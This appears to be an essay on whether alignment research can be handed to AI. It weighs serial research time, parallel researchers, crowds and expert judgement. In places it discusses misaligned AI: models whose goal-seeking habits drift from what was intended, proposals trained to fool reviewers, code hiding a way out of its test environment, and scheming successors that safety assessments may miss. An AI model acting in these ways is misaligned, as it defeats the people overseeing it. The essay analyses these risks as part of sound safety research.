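Soares pictures the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers that gain weight when they improve its predictions. At first these pick up easy facts about Alice, the person whose behaviour the model is predicting, such as that her favourite colour is blue or that after examining one neuron she moves on to the next. Once the easy facts run out, the model can improve only by predicting what Alice does in situations that neither she nor anyone else has faced before.

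In the first outcome, the model manages this by acquiring the general habits that Alice relies on, such as reflecting on a goal, removing obstacles, and gaining knowledge and options for later. These habits help predict people in nearly every situation, and they keep working in new ones. But when the model goes beyond its training, it uses them to pursue whatever goals it has, and its reflection can turn those goals into something strange. Soares adds that developers can't just switch the habits off, because the model needs them to make any progress.

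In the second outcome, the model never acquires these habits. It is harmless but useless, and its work resembles Alice's only on the surface. Where she would have finished decoding a network and begun to rethink the project, the model might decode the first neuron again, or write a lot about what it has done without getting closer to the next step.

Soares thinks a model would need far more training to learn Alice's decency than her research habits, because human behaviour contains much more evidence about how people pursue goals than about why they refrain from terrible acts. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she would not murder strangers for their money, since that is a poor way to get paperclips. A model can therefore predict her behaviour well while being wrong about her values. Soares also expects a model that is bad at gaining resources to correct the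 problem, because it can detect that it isn't gaining any, but he expects nothing similar to correct a slightly wrong sense of what is off limits.

### Why Karnofsky was not convinced

Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this argument at about 85%. Karnofsky thought the danger possible but much less likely, though he could imagine someone reaching perhaps 70% after far more detailed thought than he had given it. Soares was even more confident that catastrophe would occur, but pointed out that this confidence does not depend on this one argument, because he sees many separate ways to fail.

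Soares's confidence comes from a game he played against himself. A pessimist describes how the trained AI would go wrong, an optimist names something in the training data that would have corrected it, and the pessimist looks for a subtler failure. Soares expects the pessimist to win, but he admits that the examples are all invented and that it is hard to agree on which side's are more far-fetched. The 85% therefore rests on an intuition that other people can't easily check, which is a reason not to put much weight on it, even though it may be right.

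Karnofsky had two main doubts. First, he thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI avoid egregiously bad acts, which is a low bar compared with sharing all of Alice's values. Second, he thought good research may need narrower abilities than Soares supposes, and that this might matter more. He could imagine a system that is dumb in many ways and reflects little on its goals, but still does alignment research of any quality. He also had his own view of how creative work happens, and he believed that several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was not at all sure they had really understood it.

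In a comment on the write-up, Wentworth said he recognised in his own research the habit that worried Soares. He had spent several weeks trying to show that certain probability distributions must take a specific form, then became convinced that they don't. The next step was to ask why he had wanted the result and how else he could get what he was after. An AI with the same habit might be told to work out corrigibility and find that the original version is impossible. If it then looks for another way to get what it wants, any difference between its actual goal and the intended one becomes a loophole.

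Wentworth still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, because they disagree about what limits the speed of intellectual progress. He understands Soares to believe that the slow part is noticing where one's models are wrong and letting go of them. Wentworth thinks that, for fairly competent researchers, the slow part is finding useful, correct partial models among exponentially many possibilities. He thinks replacing the wrong parts of an old model is quick by comparison.

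If Wentworth is right, extra hours of research matter more relative to insight, because many researchers, or many runs of a predictor, can divide a search through possibilities among themselves. Extra hours may help less when progress requires abandoning a wrong model, because one person has to do that first, and a thousand people who share the mistake won't necessarily do it any sooner. Wentworth still doubts plans to outsource alignment research to AI, for other reasons.

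Karnofsky also proposed a test for each side. He thought Soares should change his mind if AIs became the top contributors to papers that match at least the weaker entries on a list of respected alignment work, while still seeming silly in other ways and showing few signs of reflecting on their goals. He did not claim that many such papers would save anyone. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* and alignment had nothing comparable. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, so the first half of that condition arguably holds for mathematics, and whether the second half holds depends on what they have done in alignment. Soares expected the results to be hard to interpret, because he considers a lot of admired alignment work obviously hopeless.

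### When human-level work is dangerous to obtain

The thought experiment requires only research as good as Alice's, and Alice is a human being. Soares fears that training a model until it can match her will produce an agent with goals of its own. This is different from claiming that her research would be too weak to solve alignment, a problem developers could in principle fix by asking for better research. If matching her is already dangerous, asking for better research increases the danger, and asking for less gives up the insight they wanted. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

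The danger comes from the method of copying human insight, not from the insight itself. When a commenter suggested speeding up the real Alice's thinking a hundredfold, perhaps by brain emulation, Karnofsky answered that he and Soares would probably both call that safe, though much less realistic in the near term. Hubinger and colleagues assume a model that only forecasts Alice, so any goals in its output are hers. Soares doubts that this would still be true of a model capable of forecasting her best work. Yudkowsky thinks that because words record only the surface of human thought, a system trained purely on human text probably can't become powerful unless it contains "inner intelligences" that figure people out, and that it would then no longer work as an imitation of human thinking.

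A later reviewer, writing beneath Karnofsky's write-up, saw a weakness in his position too, arguing that Alice may never have tried to take over the world only because she never had the chance, and that plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. The reviewer suspected that Karnofsky was relying on an imitation good enough to do useful research but too poor to copy what Alice would do with such power, and wasn't sure that any imitation fits this description. The reviewer concluded that neither side had a decisive case.

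### How well the premises hold up

The first premise, that the central problems are badly posed, fits how some people who work on them talk. A commenter on *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* paraphrased Wentworth as saying that he thought he was making progress but had nothing that would definitely convince anyone, and that this was fine in a "preparadigmatic" field. But not everyone agrees that these are the central problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says the main problem is that current techniques depend on human supervision, and people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. The essay treats this as a solvable machine learning problem that lacks people and effort. In reply to Soares's survey, Christiano likewise recommended working on the hardest concrete difficulties one can understand, while expecting more to turn up later.

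Much of this dispute is about the sharp left turn. In a review of the 2025 book, the philosopher Will MacAskill says he thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, which would leave time for each generation of AI to help align the next. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* quotes the review in order to dispute it. Karnofsky also named the likelihood of a sharp left turn as one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky. If abilities grow gradually, people may be able to observe the problem in smaller pieces and state each one clearly. The first premise therefore depends on a forecast about AI progress as well as on the state of the research.

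Both sides appeal to alchemy when discussing whether a field needs unusual ideas to get past this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as their example of a field in its infancy in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another part of their supplement. Guzey points out in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* that alchemy became chemistry through better techniques, better equipment and the systematic study of materials. Ordinary work seems to have created the pattern that the field lacked.

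Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineering usually matures through trial and error. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and they think learning alignment this way would be too dangerous for humanity. Guzey's example also supports their view more than he intends, because the chemists learned a great deal but never achieved the alchemists' goal of making gold. Alignment researchers could likewise learn a lot about AI models without learning how to direct a superintelligence.

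The evidence that very few people can have the missing ideas is the weakest part of the argument. Yudkowsky relies on nobody else having written his list, but this test partly measures agreement with him, and he allows that some people might have had the knowledge without being able to write it up. The field was also tiny. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. If one in a thousand capable people could make the central contributions, and the field were a random sample of capable people, the chance that none of the 300 could make them would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Among 10,000 people, it would be less than one in 20,000. Even if Yudkowsky was right about everyone he had met, that is little evidence of how rare the ability is among people who have never tried.

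A commenter on Karnofsky's write-up suggested how ordinary work might still help. An AI could apply existing interpretability methods at great scale, and the few researchers capable of significant progress could use the results to form their next insight. They would then give the AI the improved method and repeat the process. People would do all the steps that go beyond existing patterns, so the AI would need few of the habits that worry Soares. This would make those rare researchers more productive without copying them, but only if their next idea depends on results that additional ordinary work can supply.

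## How far more or faster researchers can replace better ones

Leike and Soares both want more work on alignment, but they disagree about how much it would achieve. The time a field needs to solve a problem depends on how many researchers it has, how fast they work and how good they are. Part of the disagreement is about how much of one of these it takes to replace another.

### Work that people cannot divide

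Soares illustrates the problem with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 are made up of four pieces that each take 25 years no matter how many people are available, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

Forty people could finish this programme in 25 years, with four doing one long piece each and the other 36 doing five short pieces each. A million people would also need 25 years, since extra staff can't shorten the long pieces. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Soares concludes that bringing AGI forward by two years would then be fatal, even if doing so got all 900 years of divisible work done.

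Faster researchers would shorten the long pieces themselves. A researcher working at 50 times human speed would finish a 25-year piece in six months, so forty of them would finish the entire programme in that time. Even if the four long pieces had to be done one after another, they would take two years instead of a century.

This assumes that everything in the piece speeds up. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific progress. If a share *f* of the work runs *S* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total speed-up is

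1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Suppose researchers spend five of the 25 years waiting for experiments that run no faster than before. The other 20 years shrink to about five months, but the piece still takes 5.4 years. Some waiting is hard to avoid in AI research because a training run consists partly of computations that can't start until earlier ones finish (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). With more chips, researchers can run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

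Soares expects most of the serial time to be in theoretical work, which involves less waiting of this kind. He thinks that Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, for example, each required someone to retreat for several years and rework the concepts. Studying how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide among researchers.

He also thinks some of the serial time is spent waiting for new generations of researchers. A field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until younger people who learned them thoroughly, but are less attached to them, find a new approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a large field will struggle to fit them into five years. Faster simulated researchers would help only if the predictor could also forecast the newcomers, who don't exist yet and would have learned ideas that are not in its data.

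One commenter objected that engineering divides well, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another replied that this is true once people have specified the problem, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. A further objection is that nobody knows in advance which pieces of the work are serial. The divisible work may have to come first, because its results show which long piece is worth 25 years of one person's work.

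Soares says his actual view is more complex, and all his numbers are invented. The model shows why serial time would matter greatly if alignment needs much of it, but gives no evidence of how much alignment needs.

### Diminishing returns and a ceiling

Most research lies somewhere between perfectly divisible and strictly serial. Economists often describe it with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

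(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the research input (for example, the number of researchers) and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and *λ* measures how much adding researchers at any one time speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, but less than doubles it if *λ* is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way.

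For a constant number of researchers, one can solve the equation for the time it takes to get from level *A*₀ to level *A*₁:

*T* = (*A*₁^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / (*βθI*^*λ*)

Multiplying the number of researchers by *k* therefore divides the time by *k*^*λ*, whatever the value of *β*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a *λ* of 3/4. At that value, having 100 times as many researchers divides the time by about 32. With a *λ* of 1/2, it divides the time by only 10. Making the same researchers and their experiments 100 times faster always divides the time by 100, so *λ* determines how many more researchers are needed to match a given increase in speed.

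The evidence suggests that *λ* is well below 1. Erdil and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". On a smaller scale, *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output rises less than proportionally with their number of co-authors, probably because large collaborations take a lot of effort to manage. Star scientists were significantly more efficient in this respect.

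Precise values are not very reliable, though. Erdil and colleagues warn that the data often can't even rule out a *λ* of zero, mainly because research inputs and outputs are so hard to measure. The measurement problem is worse for alignment, where researchers don't agree on what would count as *A*.

The equation also puts no upper limit on the speedup. With a *λ* of 3/4, a million times as many researchers would finish 25 years of work in about seven hours. Trammell considers this kind of extrapolation implausible. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers will do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

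He therefore treats the effective research input as whichever is smaller, the amount of research labour and equipment available or the amount that people can use at once, given their current means of dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. He calls these means "parallelization technology", and his example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Soares's toy model has a simple limit of this kind, since adding people beyond the fortieth does not bring the finish any closer.

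Better technology can raise the ceiling on how many researchers a project can use. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling. After that, the benefit of adding more researchers depends on how quickly the ceiling keeps rising. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual growth models still hold. If it rises more slowly, automated research may still accelerate, but more slowly, or settle at a higher but steady growth rate.

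Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are less worried about bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The question is unsettled because, according to Trammell, hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

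The computing power needed for experiments can also limit how much additional researchers help. An alignment team might gain thousands of automated researchers and still be unable to test most of their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. It also reports that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

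A low ceiling on research into AI *capabilities* would help alignment, because it would leave more years for alignment work that has to be done in sequence. The bad case is a high ceiling for capabilities and a low one for alignment. This is quite plausible, because capabilities researchers can divide work around shared measures of success, while there is no agreed way to divide up much of alignment theory.

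### Insight as the best of many attempts

Growth models add up many contributions. If a field is waiting for a single idea, the total matters less than the best attempt.

If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, going from 100 to 10,000 independent attempts raises the expected best from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Another hundredfold increase adds only about one more standard deviation.

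The rarer the needed idea, the more ordinary researchers it takes to make up for a given difference in quality. If the idea must be five standard deviations above the average attempt, an ordinary researcher reaches that level about once in 3.5 million tries. A researcher whose average is one standard deviation higher reaches it about once in 32,000 tries, and is therefore worth about 110 ordinary researchers. If the idea must be only three standard deviations above the average, the same researcher is worth about 17.

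More attempts make up for lower quality much better if quality has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme successes are less rare than under a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an attempt exceeds quality *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), and the expected best of *n* attempts grows roughly as *n*^(1/*α*) when *α* is above 1. With an *α* of 2, a hundred times as many attempts give a best result about ten times as good. Only four ordinary researchers are then needed to match one whose attempts are all twice as good, however rare the idea they are looking for.

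Scientific success is uneven. *Birth of prominent scientists* examined 6,549 papers from 1984 to 2001 and defined stars as scientists more than one standard deviation above the average in articles or citations. Depending on the definition, these stars published 28% to 42% of the articles and received about half of all citations. The figures are compatible with a heavy tail, but they are weak evidence about *α* for ideas because famous scientists also attract citations through their fame.

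If the needed idea is one that human researchers could never produce, increasing *n* makes no difference. This is the strong form of insight-limitation. We can't tell from a long series of failures whether the idea is impossible for humans or merely very rare.

The calculation so far assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the quality of any two copies' attempts at the same problem. If quality follows a bell curve, each attempt's quality is the sum of a part shared by all copies and an individual part. Running more copies improves only the best individual part, so the expected best is √(1 − *ρ*) times what independent attempts would give.

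| Attempts | Bell curve, independent | Bell curve, *ρ* = 0.5 | Bell curve, *ρ* = 0.9 | Pareto with *α* = 2, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 100 |

The bell-curve columns show the expected best result in standard deviations above the average, and the Pareto column shows it relative to the expected best of 100 attempts. If the copies' results have a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten thousand copies is about as good as the best of five or six independent researchers. At a correlation of 0.5, it is almost as good as the best of 200.

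Trammell makes the same point with physicists. Even if every copy of a current model were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the copies would share their biases. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones. A model that predicts human researchers could reduce shared biases by predicting different people, though some would be worse than the best. This can be worthwhile if the quality of results follows a bell curve. If the results of 10,000 copies of someone one standard deviation above average have a correlation of 0.9, the best is expected to be about 2.2 standard deviations above average. The best from 100 independent, average researchers is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

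All these figures also depend on someone being able to pick out the best attempt. Two of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considered this harder than producing many ideas.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares has claimed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many highly skilled people doesn't seem to finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each newcomer with enough vision to lead research pursues a new direction. Adding Wentworth to the field doesn't speed up Yudkowsky or Christiano, whose programmes don't help each other either. Soares thinks assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague might double a leading researcher's speed. He has tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, without success.

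In another simplified model, Soares supposes that every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Even with a thousand leaders, the first success would still come 30 years after the first one started. He admits that real approaches take different amounts of time, so adding people makes the first success come somewhat sooner.

A commenter replied that when results are heavy-tailed, pursuing separate directions can be very valuable even if no researcher speeds up another. In a simulation of that case, the expected best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the commenter agreed that Soares is still right if every attempt needs some minimum time to produce results. More attempts would then improve the best result but wouldn't produce it any sooner than that minimum.

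The failure to stack may also be a result of the field's size. Another commenter, drawing on experience in academia, estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would share an approach to a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one such match is only about 4% to 20%. A thousand form almost 500,000 pairs, which would give about 500 to 2,500 matches. If these rough odds are right, Soares's observation would be expected in a small field, and a larger one would stack better.

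Simulated researchers avoid the matching problem. Soares mentions Napoleon, who might have won his wars if he could have been everywhere at once but never found generals who shared his spark. A predictor that can forecast one leading researcher can forecast a hundred copies of that researcher, who can divide the work. Their shared approach makes their work easy to combine, but also makes their attempts correlated. Copies are therefore useful when a promising approach has plenty of divisible work left, and much less useful while the field is still looking for the right approach.

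### Crowds against chess champions

Chess offers a test of whether many weaker players can replace one very strong one. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had about a day per move, and the team chose its moves by vote. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that voted over the internet in 1996. This time the organisers added a discussion forum and four teenage chess stars who recommended moves.

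The team played far better than you would expect from a simple vote. On move 10 it chose a move not found in any recorded game, which one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, had discovered and analysed. She then collected everybody's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of variations, so people duplicated less work and could see why a move was good. In Trammell's terms, the tree was parallelization technology. The team followed Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

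Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Later computer analysis showed that the team could still have reached a draw from move 54. Three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have held the draw, but the team followed Krush because she had usually been right, and her move lost.

Later games had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 players in 2024. In 2025, more than 143,000 players drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. According to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the players had five coaches, cast 508,000 votes and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments in six weeks. They nearly lost on move 5, when 35% voted for a move that would have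 given away a piece and the better move won by only 700 votes.

Well-organised crowds can evidently come close to a champion, but they did not beat one in any of these games. The 1999 result is also hard to credit to average players, since the team had chess programs and help from Russian grandmasters, one of whom found an important defensive move. Chess also suits crowds better than alignment does, because everyone agrees on the rules and the goal, and a player who suspects a mistake can often prove it by showing the opponent's reply.

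### Average scientists and stars

The history of science is a closer comparison to alignment research, though it is harder to interpret. The Ortega hypothesis, attributed to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that top research depends on the work of many average scientists. The rival Newton hypothesis is that leading scientists mainly build on the work of other leading scientists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested Ortega's view against Newton's using papers published in 2003 across the sciences and the earlier papers those cited. If Ortega was right, highly cited and less cited papers should refer to medium-impact work equally often. In all the fields they examined, they instead found that highly cited papers referred more often to work that was itself highly cited, as Newton's view implies.

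This citation pattern counts against the idea that any additional research is as good as any other. But a reference list is a poor record of what a discovery depended on. A scientist may avoid a dead end because of somebody's failed experiment, or use a routine measurement from a textbook, without citing the people who did the work. So top researchers could still need a lot of ordinary work that they don't cite.

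Unexpected deaths of star scientists give a more direct test, because they remove the star while most other things stay the same. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors compared the collaborators of eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly with similar scientists whose star colleagues lived. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* puts the loss in the collaborators' productivity at 5% to 8%, and reports no effect on how their networks of co-authors developed. So stars contribute something that their colleagues can't easily replace, but most of the colleagues' output doesn't depend on them. The figure leaves out the papers the stars would have written, which are probably the larger loss if a field depends on rare insight.

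In later work, Azoulay and his co-authors studied the dead scientists' whole fields. Former collaborators published less there, while outsiders published more, drew on different earlier research and wrote a disproportionate share of the highly cited papers. Some of these outsiders may have had good ideas all along but stayed away while the star dominated the field. A thousand simulated copies of one leading alignment researcher could have the opposite effect, by filling the field with that person's approach when it needs people who would try something else.

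## Whether people can recognise good alignment research

The earlier estimates of how far many attempts can replace better ones assumed that somebody picks out the best attempt. If nobody can, extra hours only produce more papers, and a rare insight among them may go unnoticed. So besides hours and ideas, alignment may also lack the ability to tell good results from bad ones.

Suppose the quality of research attempts and the scores reviewers give them both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r* between them. On average, the highest-scoring attempt is then *r* times as far above average quality as the best attempt. If *r* is 0.3, choosing from 100 attempts gives a result about 0.75 standard deviations above average, and choosing from 10,000 gives about 1.2. If *r* is 0.6, choosing from 100 attempts gives about 1.5. In this example, doubling the correlation improves the result more than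 producing 100 times as many attempts.

### The ignorant client

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to automating alignment research will be poor judgement by the people outsourcing it. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to be in the client's position, not knowing what they need or which requests make sense, even if they hire a better expert.

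In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it just proposed. The model answers by predicting what text would usually follow such a question on the internet, which has nothing to do with what would actually happen. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

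A client also has to choose the expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who argues that a company without taste can't make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer, because it can't tell who is great. Similarly, users of a predictor have to choose whom it simulates. If they can't tell an expert's writing from a confident amateur's, they won't know which of their prompts worked, and they can't improve by trial and error because they won't notice the failures.

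Better software could prevent some mistakes, but its designers would have to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to hand alignment to AI to learn more about the hardest parts of alignment themselves. Even partial understanding should help. Christiano, who is much more hopeful about automation, agrees that people who are good at alignment are more likely to know what to look for.

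A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought it missed the main source of hope, which is that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. If this were mostly false, somebody who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer suggested training an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but warned that people who can't judge alignment research can't test whether this training carries over to it. A reckless company might also consult its AI and follow reckless advice. The reviewer expected outsourcing to be of some use only to developers who move one step at a time and have strong safeguards against deception.

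### Checking and producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, so people could leave most of the research to AI and concentrate on judging it. For example, companies spend far less effort assessing employees than the employees spend on their jobs, and if the assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better. People can also compare smartphones that they could never build.

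But employers and phone buyers see the results of their choices. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which buyers can't check without laboratory equipment, and many of which lack the advertised benefits or ingredients. Someone who relies on research about aligning superintelligence is more like a supplement buyer than a phone buyer, because the decisive result comes only after the superintelligence exists.

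Leike's most relevant evidence is about academic papers. Writing one for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, whereas four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Chance would produce much of this agreement, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and both be wrong. Still, the figures show that a few hours of reading reveal something about a paper, at least about whether it will get into NeurIPS.

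How much easier it is to check research than to produce it depends on the kind of result. Mathematical proofs are the best case, because a computer can verify every step, however strange the reasoning. But the computer confirms only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. As Carlsmith notes, formal methods can't settle whether a formal definition captures the intended intuitive concept, and much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in its definitions.

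Other researchers can repeat an experiment, vary it and test further predictions, but saying what the result means is harder. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects that some alignment experiments don't measure what the experimenters think they measure, and that finding out which would take conceptual work. Nobody can safely run some other experiments. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the British AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls these "unsafe to verify" tasks. Leike gives a small-scale example. If AI-written code might contain a way to break out of its test environment, reviewers have to judge it without running it, and rewriting it themselves may be easier than finding the flaw.

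A new conceptual framework is even harder to judge. In the discussion under Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth argued that checking is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have precise formulations of the things they study. Alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano answered that people also recognise good formulations far more easily than they invent them.

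Another participant gave the example of cryptography, where designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only a tenth of the effort already spent finding out which attacks a good cipher must resist. If so, most of the work went into learning how to judge ciphers, and checking one looks easy now only because that work has been done. Alignment researchers have not done the equivalent work, so Christiano's comparison with established fields applies less well to judging a new framework than to checking a proof.

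Leike distinguished two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people can reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals, which he thought was unlikely to be true. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was generally optimistic about this. In earlier work at OpenAI, people found 50% more flaws with help from a model that wrote critiques than they found alone, though the task isn't hard for humans.

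He also pointed out that accepting a bad proposal is worse than rejecting a good one, because more computing power can produce more good ones. Suppose 1% of proposals are good. If reviewers accept 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones, only about 15% of the accepted proposals are good. If they accept half of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones, that share rises to about 83%.

### Proposals selected to look good

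Wentworth's main objection to Leike's post was that a system trained to produce proposals that impress reviewers will also learn to produce ones that fool them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. Another participant illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Among all texts of a certain length, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one. Closer reading would rule out some of the incorrect proposals, but possibly not nearly enough.

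Christiano objected that the same counting argument applies to texts written by humans, yet humans' persuasive proposals are not almost all wrong. People mostly look for true ideas rather than picking persuasive texts at random, and that search leads them to a tiny, much better subset of those texts. Wentworth agreed that the process of producing a proposal matters, but said that people can trust that process in their own thinking and can't yet trust it in an AI's.

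Christiano thought that fooling reviewers is obviously easier than doing good work when the reviewers have little time. He expected good work to become easier quite quickly with long evaluations and well-informed critics pointing out holes. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much scrutiny this would take for alignment research.

### Using experiments to judge concepts

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest domains, researchers try to improve a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In ordinary empirical science, researchers must interpret their results, but they can test the interpretations. He defines conceptual research as work that people can't evaluate by experiment or formal proof, so they can only think and argue about it. By this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, since physicists could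 test its predictions.

His plan is to automate the empirical part of alignment research first and use it to make the conceptual part easier to judge. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Automated researchers could also study how a model's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to other tasks, and look for signs of scheming inside the model. People who can't assess a new theory directly might then at least have good reasons to trust the system that produced it.

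However, researchers need questions with known answers to test an oversight method, and philosophy and long-range forecasting have few of those. Carlsmith also doubts that dividing a task into small pieces always helps. A giant team of average crowdworkers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however small the pieces. If oversight methods turn out to be weak, he hopes interpretability will partly compensate. He notes that even Yudkowsky thinks people can see and verify the results of interpretability work.

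The commenter who doubted what alignment experiments measure also questioned the order of the plan, arguing that if good experiments depend on conceptual judgement, training an AI mainly on experimental feedback will produce a good experimenter only by luck. Carlsmith can point to biology and physics, where people have made a lot of progress with imperfect concepts and companies have strong incentives to solve similar evaluation problems. But he concedes that the solutions might come too late for alignment.

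For now, researchers tend to automate what they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had their agents work on failures that public benchmarks already track, because they found it hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI. Leike suggests in *Alignment is not solved* that in other areas people could write a scoring guide, let the models optimise for it and revise the guide until it is hard to exploit. This could turn some fuzzy research into something like Carlsmith's easiest kind, as long as people notice when a model exploits the guide.

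### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues examine what happens if people don't notice. The decision to deploy Agent N+1 depends on an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming, which they call the *overall safety assessment*. The estimate has to be calibrated to the real risk, and that risk has to be low. If Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people can judge its research well enough for the next round. They assume that Agent N is not sabotaging anything, but worry that honest work can still lead to a confident and wrong assessment.

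They place research tasks on a scale that Leike introduced. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. *Fuzzy* tasks do not, but some are still easy to supervise. For instance, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. The dangerous tasks are *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy ones, for which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, 19th-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up.

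Safety assessments involve at least two such tasks. Researchers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it does harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. They must then combine the results. Work that seems clear-cut also involves many small judgements. For example, an agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide what to look for, how to build the test and what counts as a failure.

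Human researchers make mistakes in all of this as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research will be harder to find:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
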